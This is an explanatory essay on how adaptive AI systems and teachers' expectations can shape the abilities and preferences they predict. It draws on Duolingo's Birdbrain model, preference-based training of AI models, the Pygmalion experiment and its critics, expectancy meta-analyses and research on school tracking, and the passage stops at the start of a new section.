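# When AI systems shape the abilities and preferences they are meant to serve

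## What does it mean for a system to shape the person it serves?

Adaptive systems are computer programs that adjust what they offer to an estimate of what a person can do or wants. Tutoring software picks the next exercise based on a student's earlier answers, a video feed picks the next clip based on earlier clicks, and a chat assistant with a memory adjusts its answers based on past conversations. The estimate is based on the person's behaviour, which depends partly on what the program has already shown them. For example, a student who sees only easy exercises leaves a record of easy exercises. The program can therefore help create the ability or taste that it appears to detect.

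Teachers formed expectations of their students and acted on them long before software made similar estimates. Since the 1940s, sociologists and psychologists have studied how such expectations can shape the people they concern, often in classrooms. AI adds scale, since one program can make these estimates for millions of people at once. It also complicates the problem, because developers train many AI systems to satisfy human preferences that the systems themselves may alter.

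### The loop in four steps

The process runs as a loop: the system forms an estimate, acts on it, observes the response and forms a new estimate. Duolingo, the language-learning app, runs a well-documented version. Its researchers explain in IEEE Spectrum's *How Duolingo’s AI Learns What You Need to Learn* how Birdbrain, the app's prediction model, works out the chance that a given learner will get a given exercise right. The first version, from 2020, kept one number for the difficulty of each exercise and one for the ability of each learner. It combined them in a logistic model, which in its simplest form reads

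$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a-d)}}$$

where $a$ is the ability estimate, the system's current guess at what the learner can do, and $d$ is the difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance is one half. After an answer the model shifts both numbers, much as the Elo system adjusts the ratings of chess players after a game. A wrong answer lowers the ability estimate and raises the difficulty. The size of the shift depends on how surprising the answer was: a beginner who solves a hard exercise moves the numbers a lot, while a correct answer that the model already expected hardly moves them. Another part of the software then uses the predictions to choose exercises for the next lesson. (The second version describes each learner by 40 numbers instead of one and updates them within minutes, but the cycle is the same.)

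Now suppose that an algebra tutor works by the same rule, and that a new student, Dana, takes its first quiz after a bad night and misses questions she would normally get right. Her true ability on the tutor's scale is 1, but the tutor estimates it at −1. Its content policy, the rule by which it chooses the next task from its estimate, is to set exercises that it predicts she will get right 80 percent of the time. Since she is better than the estimate, she gets about 97 percent of them right. Each correct answer raises the estimate only a little, because the model already predicted that she would probably succeed. An exercise of difficulty 0 would, on average, move the estimate almost three times as far, because the model would give her a 27 percent chance of success when her real chance is 73 percent. The tutor does not set that exercise, because its estimate implies that the exercise is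 too hard for her.

If Dana's ability stayed the same, the estimate would eventually catch up. But she spends weeks practising what she already knows while her classmates go on to quadratic equations, so she learns less than she would have. The estimate slowly rises, and at some point it may match the ability she is left with, making the tutor's predictions about her accurate from then on.

The same thing can happen with tastes. On a busy day, a new user asks an assistant for the news in three lines. The assistant estimates that he likes his news short, keeps it short from then on, and counts each summary he reads without complaint as evidence that its estimate was right. After some months he may have lost patience with long articles, or he may still like them but never see one. The record of his behaviour would look much the same either way. Commercial assistants already have the features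 needed for such a loop. OpenAI describes lessons in ChatGPT's study mode that adapt to the user's level based on skill questions and memory of previous chats. Aguirre's *ChatGPT Edu Study Mode Now Available* lists examples and tips that draw on past chats when memory is on.

### Merton's definition

The sociologist Robert K. Merton named the general pattern in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), defining it as "a false definition of the situation" that sets off "a new behavior which makes the originally false conception come true". In his best-known example, set in 1932, a rumour of insolvency makes depositors rush to withdraw their money from a sound bank, and the bank fails. In another, a student is so sure of failing an exam that he worries instead of studying, and fails. Merton remarked that a prediction about people becomes part of their situation, unlike predictions about Halley's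 comet, which do not affect its orbit. He called the result a "reign of error", because the prophet can point to the actual course of events as proof of having been right all along.

Merton's main subject was race in America. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions, saying that they broke strikes. Thousands of Black workers, shut out of the unions and many jobs, took work that employers offered during strikes. Merton observed that Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared in industries where the unions later let Black workers in. He read this as a historical test of which came first, the exclusion or the strikebreaking.

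The sociologist Michael Biggs later made that sort of test part of the definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) gives the example of a teacher who believes that a student has great ability and therefore teaches her better, and the student becomes a high achiever. The belief fulfilled itself if the student would have done badly had the teacher thought her mediocre, but if she would have done just as well, the belief only reflected the ability she already had.

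This avoids a difficulty in Merton's wording, because sometimes there is no prior fact for the belief to be false about. When police charge an unruly crowd and the crowd fights back, it is hard to say whether the crowd was "really" peaceable beforehand, but easier to say whether it would have dispersed had the police held back. Biggs therefore speaks of beliefs that are false or arbitrary, where "arbitrary" means that a different belief would have created a different reality. The point matters more for tastes than for algebra, because Dana had some level of skill before her quiz, while the man with the news summaries may never have had a settled view on how long a summary should be.

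Biggs adds the condition that at least some of the people involved wrongly think the belief merely reflected reality. This mistake is easy to make because beliefs often do just reflect reality. A looser term, self-fulfilling prediction, covers any prediction that comes true at least partly because someone made it and acted on it, whether or not anyone makes this mistake. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of predictions that change what they predict, gives the example of a bank's risk model. The bank charges customers a higher interest rate if the model rates them as likely to default, which makes them more likely to default.

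### Three reasons why a prediction matches the outcome

Dana's tutor predicts mediocre results for her at the end of the year, and she gets them. We can learn very little from that match alone. Jussim (2007), in *Teacher Expectations*, separates three explanations for such a match. The expectation may have been accurate, so that Dana would have done no better under another tutor. It may have biased the measurement; for example, a teacher who thinks poorly of a student may give the same essay a lower mark, without affecting what the student has learned. Or it may have changed the student, who now knows less. The part of a person's outcome caused by someone else's expectation is usually called the expectancy effect, although Jussim also uses the phrase for biased judgment.

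Jussim's later *Précis of Social Perception and Social Reality* (2017) concludes that self-fulfilling prophecies are real but on average weak, and that people's perceptions of one another are at least moderately accurate. Anyone who suspects a loop therefore has to rule out first that the expectation was accurate from the start.

One way to separate bias from real change is to compare two measures, only one of which is controlled by the person with the expectation. Jussim reports that teachers' expectations predict grades better than they predict standardized test scores, even after researchers allow for earlier grades and achievement. Teachers give the grades but don't mark the tests, so the difference is most likely bias. Duolingo's controlled trials of Birdbrain had a similar problem. They measured learning by how quickly people advanced to harder material, but Birdbrain's predictions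 help decide which material people get, so the system being tested had some influence on the measure. The trials found gains in learning by that measure and in time spent on the app. An exam written by someone else would be a more independent test, for Dana as well as for Duolingo's users.

An outside exam cannot show whether the prediction about Dana was accurate all along or changed her, though, because she does poorly on it either way. One way to tell is to compare students for whom expectations differed for reasons unrelated to their ability. In the Pygmalion experiment of 1968, for example, researchers told teachers that randomly chosen pupils were about to bloom. Another way is to test predictions that nobody acts on. Duolingo at first ran its Birdbrain model in what it called shadow mode, logging the predictions and comparing them with learners' answers without using them to change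 the lessons. A correct prediction in shadow mode cannot have fulfilled itself, but that is no longer guaranteed once the same model chooses the exercises.

The size of the change also matters. Researchers usually state it as an effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (SD), the usual spread of scores in a group. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 1 SD lifts a student from the middle of the group to about the 84th percentile, where she scores higher than 84 percent of it. A gain of 0.2 SD lifts her to about the 58th percentile, and a gain of 0.1 SD to about the 54th. The psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported a very large effect in 1984, which inspired Duolingo's founders, according to the IEEE Spectrum article. He found that students with individual tutors did 2 SD better than they would have in a classroom, enough to go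 from the 50th percentile to the 98th. An effect of 0.1 SD would be too small to notice in any one student, and whether it matters depends largely on whether it fades or builds up from year to year.

### When influence is a fault

None of this makes influence bad in itself. Teaching is supposed to change people, and a tutor that didn't change Dana at all would be useless. Some predictions are even made so that people can prevent the predicted outcome. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of some American school districts, which estimate each high-school student's chance of graduating and give extra help to those with a low one. If the help works, these students graduate despite the forecast, as the district intended.

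A tutor cannot avoid influencing Dana by standing back, because it has to set some exercise, and any exercise will teach some things and leave out others. One possible way to judge this influence is to compare it with the no-system baseline, which is how a person's abilities or preferences would have developed without the system. But a tutor's whole purpose is to change what the student would otherwise have learned, so the size of the departure from that baseline cannot be what makes it wrong.

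Every first estimate contains some error, and a good feedback loop reduces it over time. The problem arises when an early estimate becomes entrenched because the system's own actions keep producing evidence for it. Duolingo's researchers point out that learners who get material that is too hard often become frustrated and quit, so a tutor with a low estimate of Dana's ability has a decent reason not to test that estimate with hard problems. This caution spares her some misery if the estimate is right, but it hides the mistake if the estimate is wrong.

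Influence can also be at fault because of who chooses its direction. People often set out to change themselves. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) mentions someone who practises an art form in order to appreciate it better. It also cites Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's observation that preferences adapt to what is available, so people may come to want only what they can get. An assistant could contribute to either kind of change. If the man with the news summaries asks for help getting back to long articles, and the assistant gives it, his tastes change at his own request. If his tastes narrow because of a default that he never chose and perhaps never noticed, the assistant has set the direction through its first guess. In neither case does the size of the change determine whether the influence is at fault. The boundary between the two cases is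 blurry, since people often accept defaults willingly and a default can be a good one.

### Preferences as a target

A tutor's designers want to raise ability. Preferences have a stranger position in current AI, because developers often use them to define what a system should do. They do this because nobody knows how to write a formula, based on a robot's sensor readings, for scrambling an egg well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that relies on human comparisons instead. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or a video-game player and marked the clip they preferred. The researchers used these choices to fit a reward model, a program that scores behaviour so that the clips people prefer tend to score higher. A learning algorithm then trained the robot to earn as high a score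 as possible, while people compared new clips and the researchers updated the reward model with their choices. About an hour of feedback was enough to train a simulated robot to do a backflip.

The model behind the scores is a close relative of the one in Duolingo's app. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of two clips, then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

and Christiano and colleagues liken it, too, to Elo ratings in chess. A hidden number explains the observable choices, and the choices reveal the number.

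Developers of language models use the same method, which they call reinforcement learning from human feedback. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual sequence in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A model first learns to imitate good answers that people have written. People then compare pairs of its answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that score well. In one example, someone asks who the president of South Africa is, and prefers an answer that names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking recent sources over one that just names Jacob Zuma. A penalty keeps the new model close to its earlier version so that it does not learn to exploit flaws in the reward model, but this penalty does not measure change in the people who use the model.

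A preference-based target is any objective that developers define by what people choose, approve of or say they want. The equation above shows the assumptions behind such a target. It allows for noise, since people do not always pick the option with the higher score, but it has no term for the system's influence on them. The score represents something the person already has, and each choice is a slightly unreliable reading of it. Liu and colleagues accordingly treat the reward as a hidden function that the developer has to infer, which presupposes that it existed before the system acted.

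Assuming that preferences are fixed is harmless when a contractor judges backflips, because an hour of clips is unlikely to change anyone's idea of a backflip. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept the assumption as reasonable when people deal with a system only briefly. They think it fails over longer periods, because people construct their preferences out of reasons and values and revise them as they learn, reflect and adapt. AI systems can also change people's preferences, and Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) build a formal model on this point in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*.

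Dana can find out how much algebra she knows by taking an exam that her tutor did not write. The man with the news summaries has no comparable test of his preferences. If after a year he always picks the three-line summary over the long article, a reward model fitted to his choices will score the summary higher, and that score will accurately reflect what he now prefers.

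## Do teachers' expectations make themselves true?

Psychologists have spent almost sixty years trying to measure how much teachers' expectations change what pupils learn. According to the National Academies, Robert Rosenthal's laboratory experiments in the 1960s showed that researchers may get the results they predict because their expectations influence the people they study. Rosenthal, a psychologist at Harvard, then ran the Pygmalion experiment with Lenore Jacobson, the principal of an elementary school in South San Francisco, to test whether teachers' expectations influence children in the same way.

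### The Oak School experiment

*Unfinished Pygmalion* (Snow, 1969), a hostile review of the book about the experiment, summarises the design. In May 1964 the children of "Oak School" sat the "Harvard Test of Inflected Acquisition", which supposedly identified children who were about to make an intellectual leap. The test was actually Flanagan's Tests of General Ability, an ordinary intelligence test that the teachers were unlikely to recognise. Scientific American (1968) printed some of the questions for the youngest children. In a verbal question, they had to cross out the picture of the thing that can be eaten, and in a reasoning question, they had to find which of five abstract drawings broke a rule that the other four followed.

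That autumn each of the 18 teachers received a list of between one and nine pupils who would probably "bloom" during the year. The lists covered about a fifth of the school. Rosenthal and Jacobson had drawn the names at random. The children took the same test again in January 1965, May 1965 and May 1966. Rosenthal and Jacobson, in *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968), report these average gains in IQ points after the first year:

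| Grade | Other children | Average gain | Named children | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 12.0 | 7 | 27.4 |
| 2 | 47 | 7.0 | 12 | 16.5 |
| 3 | 40 | 5.0 | 14 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 49 | 2.2 | 12 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 26 | 17.5 | 9 | 17.4 |
| 6 | 45 | 10.7 | 11 | 10.0 |
| All | 255 | 8.4 | 65 | 12.2 |

Across the school, the named children gained almost four points more than the rest, and most of that difference came from the first two grades. In those grades, nearly half of the named children gained 20 points or more, compared with about a fifth of the others. But the two grades had only 19 named children, and their results look odd. On the reasoning questions, the named girls gained 40 points more than the other girls, while the named boys gained 11 points less than the other boys.

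### A broken test and a failed replication

The educational psychologist Robert Thorndike attacked the test. The Shanker Institute's *False Research vs Public Schools* (1971) repeats his main finding that, in the data, one class had an average IQ of 31 and the whole first grade of an ordinary school averaged 58. Thorndike compared the test to a clock that strikes thirteen, meaning that scores this implausible cast doubt on all the others.

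Snow explains that the 31 was the average reasoning score of 19 children who took the first test in kindergarten, before they entered the slow first-grade class. The test had no norms below an IQ of 60, so someone had presumably extended the conversion table down into the range that a child reaches by guessing. One child first scored 17, then 148, 110 and 112. Jussim lists five named children with similar changes, such as from 17 to 110 and from 113 to 211, and notes that the named group's advantage disappears without them.

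A bad test does not by itself favour the named children, because they were chosen at random and both groups had the same chance of absurd scores. But in a small group, one absurd score can change the average a lot. In a group of seven, one child who climbs from 17 to 110 adds 13 points to the average gain. The teachers also gave the tests themselves, so they could have coached the children from whom they expected more. Snow adds that the teachers could not remember the names on their lists afterwards and reported that they had hardly glanced at them, which is awkward for the theory that their expectations raised the scores.

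Rosenthal repeated the experiment with Judy Evans in two schools in a small Midwestern town, where the families were mostly middle-class. Eight months after the teachers got their lists, the named children had no advantage in total or verbal IQ. On the reasoning questions, the Oak School pattern was reversed. Named boys gained over 16 points and other boys less than nine, while named girls gained about five and other girls about 15. Rosenthal and Jacobson could not readily explain this. It seems more likely that the reasoning scores were too erratic to support either result than that favourable expectations help girls in one town and hold them back in another.

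### When the expectation arrives too late

Raudenbush (1984), in *Magnitude of Teacher Expectancy Effects on Pupil IQ*, combined 18 experiments of this type to look for a pattern in the failures. On average the named children ended 0.11 SD ahead in IQ, but the result depended heavily on how long the teachers had known their pupils before they heard the false information. The average effect was 0.32 SD in the four experiments where teachers had not yet met the class, 0.26 SD after one week of contact, and 0.08 SD after two. In the eight experiments where teachers had known the class for longer, it was −0.04 SD, which is practically zero.

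The likely reason is that teachers who already know a child do not believe the researchers. In one of the late experiments, 61 percent of the teachers said afterwards that the test information had not made them expect the children to improve. Rosenthal and Evans gave out their lists after about three weeks of school, which may help explain why they found so little. The average of 0.11 SD is therefore hard to interpret, because it measures the effect of *trying* to plant an expectation, and in many of these schools the attempt probably failed.

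Raudenbush also used the 18 experiments to check Thorndike's objections. Among those that began early, the effect was about the same whether children took the test alone with an examiner (0.24 SD) or in a group (0.22 SD). It was smaller when the examiner did not know which children were on the list (0.21 SD, compared with 0.34 SD). In the one experiment that varied this on purpose, the gap was much wider, at 0.19 SD when the examiner did not know and 0.85 SD when the examiner did. So coaching or lenient testing probably explains some of the effect, but not all of it. The results should also be read cautiously because larger experiments tended to find smaller effects, and because the researchers who started early also tried harder to convince teachers. In one case the principal met each teacher privately to stress how important the invented scores were.

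Where teachers had little prior contact with the children, the effect of their expectations was 0.31 SD in the first two grades, close to nothing in grades three to six, and 0.25 SD in grade seven. The return of the effect in grade seven rules out the simple explanation that younger children are easier to mould. Raudenbush suggests that by third grade a child has a reputation in the school, which makes a stranger's false report less likely to mislead the teacher, and that the child loses this reputation on moving to junior high school. Jussim thinks that children may be more vulnerable in a new and unfamiliar situation. Under both explanations, newcomers would be the most susceptible to teachers' expectations.

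### Why the averages disagree

These experiments planted false beliefs, whereas teachers normally form their own, mainly from a child's earlier work. To study ordinary expectations, researchers record them early in the year and check whether they predict results at the end, after allowing for earlier achievement, family background and sometimes motivation. In *Teacher Expectations and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Jussim and Harber (2005) leaned towards the view that expectations predict results mainly because they are accurate. In his own summary, Jussim puts the self-fulfilling effect at a coefficient of 0.1 to 0.2, meaning that if a teacher expects 1 SD more of one pupil than of another with the same record, the first ends the year 0.1 to 0.2 SD ahead. He attributes two-thirds to three-quarters of the match between expectations and results to accuracy, and the rest to self-fulfilment.

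Other reviewers estimate much larger effects. *Pygmalion's 50th anniversary* (Timmermans, Rubie-Davies and Rjosk, 2018) lists Raudenbush's estimate of 0.11 SD alongside 0.43 SD from the education researcher John Hattie in 2009 and 0.70 SD from Rosenthal and Donald Rubin in 1978. Hattie's latest synthesis, which averages nine meta-analyses, raises his estimate to 0.58 SD (Rubie-Davies and Hattie, *The powerful impact of teacher expectations*).

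Part of the disagreement comes from using different units. A correlation of 0.1 corresponds to a gap of about 0.2 SD between two groups of equal size, so Jussim and Harber's range is closer to Hattie's than it looks. The reviews also cover different settings and outcomes. Rosenthal and Rubin's 345 studies included some from workplaces and laboratories. Raudenbush counted only effects on IQ, which is harder to change than school achievement. An earlier review that he cites found average effects of 0.38 SD on achievement and 0.16 SD on IQ.

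Publication bias probably inflates the higher estimates. Small studies produce more erratic results, and journals tend to publish the ones that find an effect. Jussim tabulated the studies of ordinary classroom expectations and found an average effect of 0.17, which fell to 0.07 when he gave larger studies more weight.

The largest figures come from comparing teachers with one another. Rubie-Davies and Hattie report differences of 0.85 to 0.92 SD between, for example, teachers who expect every pupil to make great progress and teachers who expect little from any of them. But they also report that the teachers with high expectations explain concepts more carefully, spend more time teaching and manage their classes better, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain is due to the expectation.

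### Separating optimism from good judgment

Hill and Jones (2021), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in the Classroom*, studied ordinary expectations with a method that does not require listing everything a teacher might know. Teachers in North Carolina rate each pupil's mastery of mathematics and reading from 1 to 4, just after the pupil has taken the state's multiple-choice test but before the scores arrive. Hill and Jones had about 2.5 million of these ratings from 2007 to 2013, with the matching scores.

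Pupils whose teachers rated them one level higher scored 0.84 SD higher, but this is weak evidence that the ratings affected the scores, since teachers know their pupils and can often predict how they will do. Comparing the same pupil in different years shrinks the difference to less than 0.1 SD, though even that may not be caused by expectations. A child who misses two months through illness will do worse on the test, and the teacher will rightly expect it.

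Hill and Jones therefore looked for differences in teachers' expectations that did not depend on the child. Some teachers rate almost everyone generously and others are strict. They calculated how far each teacher's ratings were above or below those predicted from the pupils' earlier scores, their classmates, the teacher's record of raising scores and other factors. They used only the teacher's pupils from other years, so that the current class could not affect the measure. Then they followed children moving between optimistic and pessimistic teachers from grade to grade.

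Economists call such a measure an instrument. It shifts the supposed cause (here the expectation), and the method works only if it affects the outcome in no other way. The effect of the expectation is then a ratio:

$$\text{effect of one level} = \frac{\text{change in score per SD of optimism}}{\text{change in rating per SD of optimism}}$$

A teacher who was 1 SD more optimistic gave ratings about 0.1 of a level higher on average. Most children would have got the same rating from any teacher, but a few near a boundary between levels were rated higher. Dividing the change in children's scores by 0.1 gives a gain of 0.067 SD for each level of expectation, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 53rd percentile. These figures imply that having a teacher who is 1 SD more optimistic raises the average child's score by less than 0.01 SD.

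The weak point is the assumption that optimism affects scores only through expectations, since an optimistic teacher could also be more patient. No test can settle this, but two checks are reassuring. The optimism measure was unrelated to teachers' experience, degrees or record of raising scores. Next year's teacher also had almost no "effect" on this year's score (0.008 SD), as expected, since that teacher hadn't met the child yet.

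Having had an optimistic teacher last year made no difference to this year's score either, except for the roughly 3 percent of students who kept the same teacher for a second year. For them, the first year's expectation raised the second year's score by about 0.18 SD per level, though that estimate is imprecise and could be due to chance. The general fading agrees with older work. Jussim's *Do Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Accumulate or Dissipate?* cites four classroom studies that followed the effect over time, and all found at least some evidence that it wore off.

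### Expectations about college

Students take tests every year, so a child has many chances to recover from a low score, but a decision about college is harder to repeat. *The Power of Teacher Expectations*, an Education Next article by Seth Gershenson and Nicholas Papageorge, describes research that they published in full with a third colleague in 2020. The research used a national survey of about 6,000 American tenth-graders, in which two teachers of each student predicted whether the student would complete a four-year degree. The survey then followed the students for a decade.

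When two teachers disagree about whether a student will earn a degree, at least one must be wrong. The researchers used such disagreements in several ways. In one analysis, they compared students whose second teachers had the same expectation but whose first teachers differed. In another, they used a teacher's general optimism, much as Hill and Jones did. A reading teacher who expected a student to earn a degree, rather than not, raised the student's chance of earning one by 18 to 20 percentage points, and a mathematics teacher by 12 to 15. For a more realistic change, a 20-point rise in a teacher's confidence, the researchers estimate that the chance rises from about 45 to 48 percent.

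Race affected how optimistic teachers were. When a Black and a white teacher judged the same Black student, 33 percent of the Black teachers expected a degree, compared with 24 percent of the white teachers. For white students there was almost no gap. Gershenson and Papageorge conclude that teachers of both races were too optimistic about their students, but that white teachers were less so about Black students. White teachers' lower expectations of Black students were therefore more accurate, but they still put those students at a disadvantage, because students are more likely to finish college when their teachers are too optimistic about them. An evaluator can therefore harm one group by judging it accurately while overestimating another.

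Students also have their own impression of what a teacher thinks of them. Researchers used classmates' reports of how much a teacher believed in students' potential in a sample of 16,176 students, and studied another 188 class sections where teachers were randomly assigned. Students made larger gains in mathematics with teachers whom the class saw as believing in them, partly because those students were less inclined to dismiss schoolwork as unimportant. Students of colour perceived less of this belief. Random assignment rules out the possibility that the most promising students ended up with the most encouraging teachers, but it does not separate the effect of the teacher's belief from that of everything else that makes a class feel believed in.

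### Four channels

Nobody observed lessons at Oak School to find out how teachers' expectations might have reached the pupils. In 1973 Rosenthal proposed four channels, which Hill and Jones summarise. When teachers expect more of a pupil, they may create a warmer *climate*, give *feedback* on work rather than on things like behaviour, offer more attention or harder material (*input*), and provide more opportunities to succeed (*output*). Monica Harris and Rosenthal combined the available research in 1985 and found that all four were related to both teachers' expectations and pupils' achievement. Climate and input had the strongest links.

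In the classroom research that Rubie-Davies and Hattie review, teachers with low expectations believed that weak pupils needed repetitive practice of basic skills, while teachers with high expectations wanted challenging work for everyone. This is a difference in input, and it closely resembles the tutor that kept Dana on easy algebra. The teachers also differed in output. Those with high expectations put demanding questions to the whole class, while those with low expectations mostly asked questions with a single right answer and brushed aside pupils who got it wrong. As for climate, even very young children could give examples of their teacher treating some classmates more kindly than others. However, much of the classroom observation dates from the 1970s and 1980s, and few researchers have since checked whether classrooms still work this way.

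There is more recent evidence on feedback. In *Self-fulfilling prophecies in the classroom*, Gentrup, Lorenz and colleagues (2020) followed 1,026 first-graders in 64 German classrooms and studied the teachers' feedback in 19 of them. According to Hill and Jones, pupils whose teachers overestimated them got more feedback on their performance, but Gentrup's team could not confirm that this feedback explained the link between expectations and learning. Most of this literature has the same gap, because it is easier to show that teachers treat pupils differently than to show which part of the treatment matters.

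Jussim condenses the four channels into two routes. In the first, pupils who get harder material and help with it learn more. A pupil could learn less through this route without noticing what the teacher thinks. In the second, high standards and support may motivate pupils, and low standards and coldness may discourage them.

### Teaching teachers to expect more

If teachers' expectations affect learning, raising them should improve it. De Boer, Timmermans and van der Werf combined 19 studies of attempts to do this. Timmermans and colleagues report that, on average, teachers' expectations rose by 0.38 SD and pupils' achievement by 0.30 SD. Some programmes tried to change teachers' behaviour, some made teachers aware of expectancy effects, and some addressed the beliefs behind low expectations. The approach seemed to matter less than whether the teachers supported the programme. The studies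 varied widely in rigour, so the averages are probably less reliable than they look.

It is also hard to tell whether these programmes work by changing teachers' expectations. In one randomized trial, researchers trained teachers in the practices of colleagues with high expectations and reported large gains in mathematics. The workshops covered grouping pupils, setting goals and creating a good atmosphere in class. Good goal-setting might help a child whatever the teacher expects, so the trial is a reason to train teachers that way but weaker evidence that higher expectations caused the gains. Jussim similarly warns that telling teachers to expect more of everyone will achieve little unless the school also provides the resources to act on it.

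Low expectations are harder to study, and most of the experiments avoided them. At Oak School, Rosenthal and Jacobson only raised teachers' expectations. In a 2007 summary, Jussim concluded that high expectations help more than low ones harm, but he later judged the evidence unclear. The largest effects he reports occurred among pupils already at a disadvantage, such as Black pupils, poorer pupils and those with a history of low marks.

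### From a teacher to a program

Raudenbush's result about timing also applies to software. A false estimate had its largest effect when the teacher had no other information about the student, and an adaptive tutor is in that position with every new student. The teachers could at least look at the child and decide that the researchers' list was nonsense, whereas a tutor that runs on an ability estimate has no comparable way to reject it.

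A tutoring program has the advantage that it can revise its estimate of a student after every answer. Jussim notes that expectations fulfil themselves more strongly when teachers are dogmatic or slow to change their minds, and a program need not be either. But whether quick revision helps depends on how the program chooses exercises. Dana's tutor updated its estimate constantly and still avoided the exercises that would have corrected it.

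We can't predict the effect of a program that only picks exercises from the size of the effect in classrooms. Teachers act through all four channels at once, while such a program works almost entirely through input. Its effect could be smaller because it can't be warmer to some students than to others, or larger because it controls every exercise the student sees.

Schools also limit the damage by giving children a new teacher, usually every year. In Hill and Jones's data, a teacher's general optimism was practically unrelated to the next teacher's, so a child who had a pessimistic teacher in fourth grade was hardly more likely to have another in fifth. A tutoring program that keeps a student's record from year to year takes away that fresh start. The closest human comparison is the small group of children who stayed with the same teacher. For them, the effect of the first year's expectation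 appeared to continue into the second.

The last difference is that copies of a program share their mistakes. According to a research grant listed on Grantome, a database of grants, one person's false belief has a modest effect on another. The grant is for studying whether these effects add up when many people hold the *same* false belief. Jussim doubts that they add up to much in schools, because studies of ordinary classrooms already include the influence of all of a child's teachers. But those teachers were separate people who often disagreed. Gershenson and Papageorge describe Desiree Martinez, a Los Angeles student who told one teacher that she dreamed of attending UCLA. The teacher sighed and said that such students only got their hearts broken. Martinez went to another teacher, who encouraged her, and she earned her degree. If one program had estimated her ability in every subject,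 she would have had to look outside it for a second opinion.

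## Does sorting students by predicted ability widen the gaps between them?

Schools act on predictions about students most visibly through tracking, which sorts students into different schools, classes or curricula by measured or predicted ability. A student can escape a track less easily than one teacher's opinion. A teacher who underrates a student may still ask her a hard question, but if her school leaves functions out of its mathematics course, as some low-track schools in Germany do, nobody there will find out whether she could have understood them.

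### From separate schools to a track of one

In Germany, Austria and the Netherlands, children go to different types of secondary school after four or six years of primary school, which researchers call between-school tracking. English-speaking countries more often use within-school tracking, where students attend the same school but take different classes, such as basic or advanced mathematics. Some schools group children more flexibly. Success for All, a programme first tried in Baltimore, regroups elementary-school children from different grades by reading level for a few hours a day.

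An adaptive tutor in effect puts each student in her own track. Her curriculum can differ from her neighbour's as much as if they attended separate schools, but the tutor can in principle change her placement after every answer. It also avoids the weaker classmates and reluctant teachers that often make low tracks worse. The most relevant evidence from schools is therefore about what happens when teaching is based on predicted ability, and how students get out of a wrong placement.

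### Wider gaps without higher averages

Supporters of tracking argue that teachers can teach better when students in a class are at a similar level. Critics reply that students in the lower classes lose their able classmates and often get worse teaching. *The Effect of School Tracking on Student Achievement and Inequality* (Terrin and Triventi, 2022) combined 53 analyses of secondary schools to measure the effect on whole school systems. Tracking had no statistically significant effect on average achievement (−0.063 SD), but it increased inequality, which included both the spread of scores and the influence of family background, by 0.117 SD. Most of the analyses used PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, on which students gain roughly 0.25 to 0.33 SD in a school year. The increase in inequality is worth between a third and almost half of a year's learning.

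The average effect on achievement may be close to zero because gains at the top cancel out losses at the bottom. Another possible reason is that some countries start tracking only shortly before students take the PISA test. The individual estimates varied far more than chance would explain, so the average is a poor guide to what would happen in any one country.

Countries with tracking also differ from other countries in wealth, culture and spending on schools. Many researchers get around this by using the fact that no country tracks children in primary school. If $G$ is the size of the gap between students at about age 10 or 15, they calculate

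$$\text{effect} = (G_{15} - G_{10})_{\text{tracking countries}} - (G_{15} - G_{10})_{\text{other countries}}$$

so that any lasting difference between the two groups of countries cancels out. *Early tracking and different types of inequalities in achievement* (2021) applies this method to 20 years of international tests in 75 countries and regions. Tracking widened the gap between children from different social backgrounds and, to a lesser extent, the overall spread of scores. There was no evidence that it improved performance. However, the estimates differed considerably between the tests, because there are few countries to compare.

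Brinkmann, Huth-Stöckle and colleagues (2024), in *Achievement or Social Background?*, used similar data and found that early tracking makes the students within each school more alike in achievement, and that it can also increase social segregation between schools. So tracking produces the uniform classes that its supporters want, but the promised rise in average achievement does not seem to follow. The social gap arises partly because schools don't sort by achievement alone. Terrin and Triventi note that well-off parents are more likely to choose the academic track than poorer parents whose children have similar marks, and that teachers' recommendations can also favour well-off families.

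Terrin and Triventi expected separate schools to increase inequality more than separate classes within a school, but found the opposite. One explanation they suggest is a self-fulfilling prophecy. Students in the basic class see the advanced class every day and may feel inferior, and teachers who know which students are in which class may lower their standards. This explanation would fit research on teachers' expectations, but Terrin and Triventi did not test it.

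The gap can widen without the students at the bottom learning less. In *Patterns, Determinants, and Consequences of Ability Tracking*, Antonovics, Black and colleagues measured tracking in Texas public schools from 2011 to 2019 by how well the earlier scores of a student's classmates predict the student's own. If a school assigned students to classes at random, their classmates' scores would predict very little. EconoFact's *Does Sorting Students by Ability Improve Learning or Increase Disparity?*, a summary of the research, reports that classes explained 44 percent of the variation in students' earlier scores, compared with 17 percent for schools. Much of the sorting therefore happened within schools, even though most American children go to school where they live.

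The researchers then compared students' scores in third grade with their scores five years later. For students who started at the 75th percentile, one standard deviation more tracking in middle school was associated with a rise of 1.3 percentiles. For the lowest scorers, it made no difference. Antonovics and colleagues conclude that tracking may increase inequality "by raising the ceiling". The effect is small and could reflect other differences between schools. Schools with more tracking also tended to put their lowest scorers in smaller classes, which may have offset any harm from tracking.

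### An experiment with equal resources

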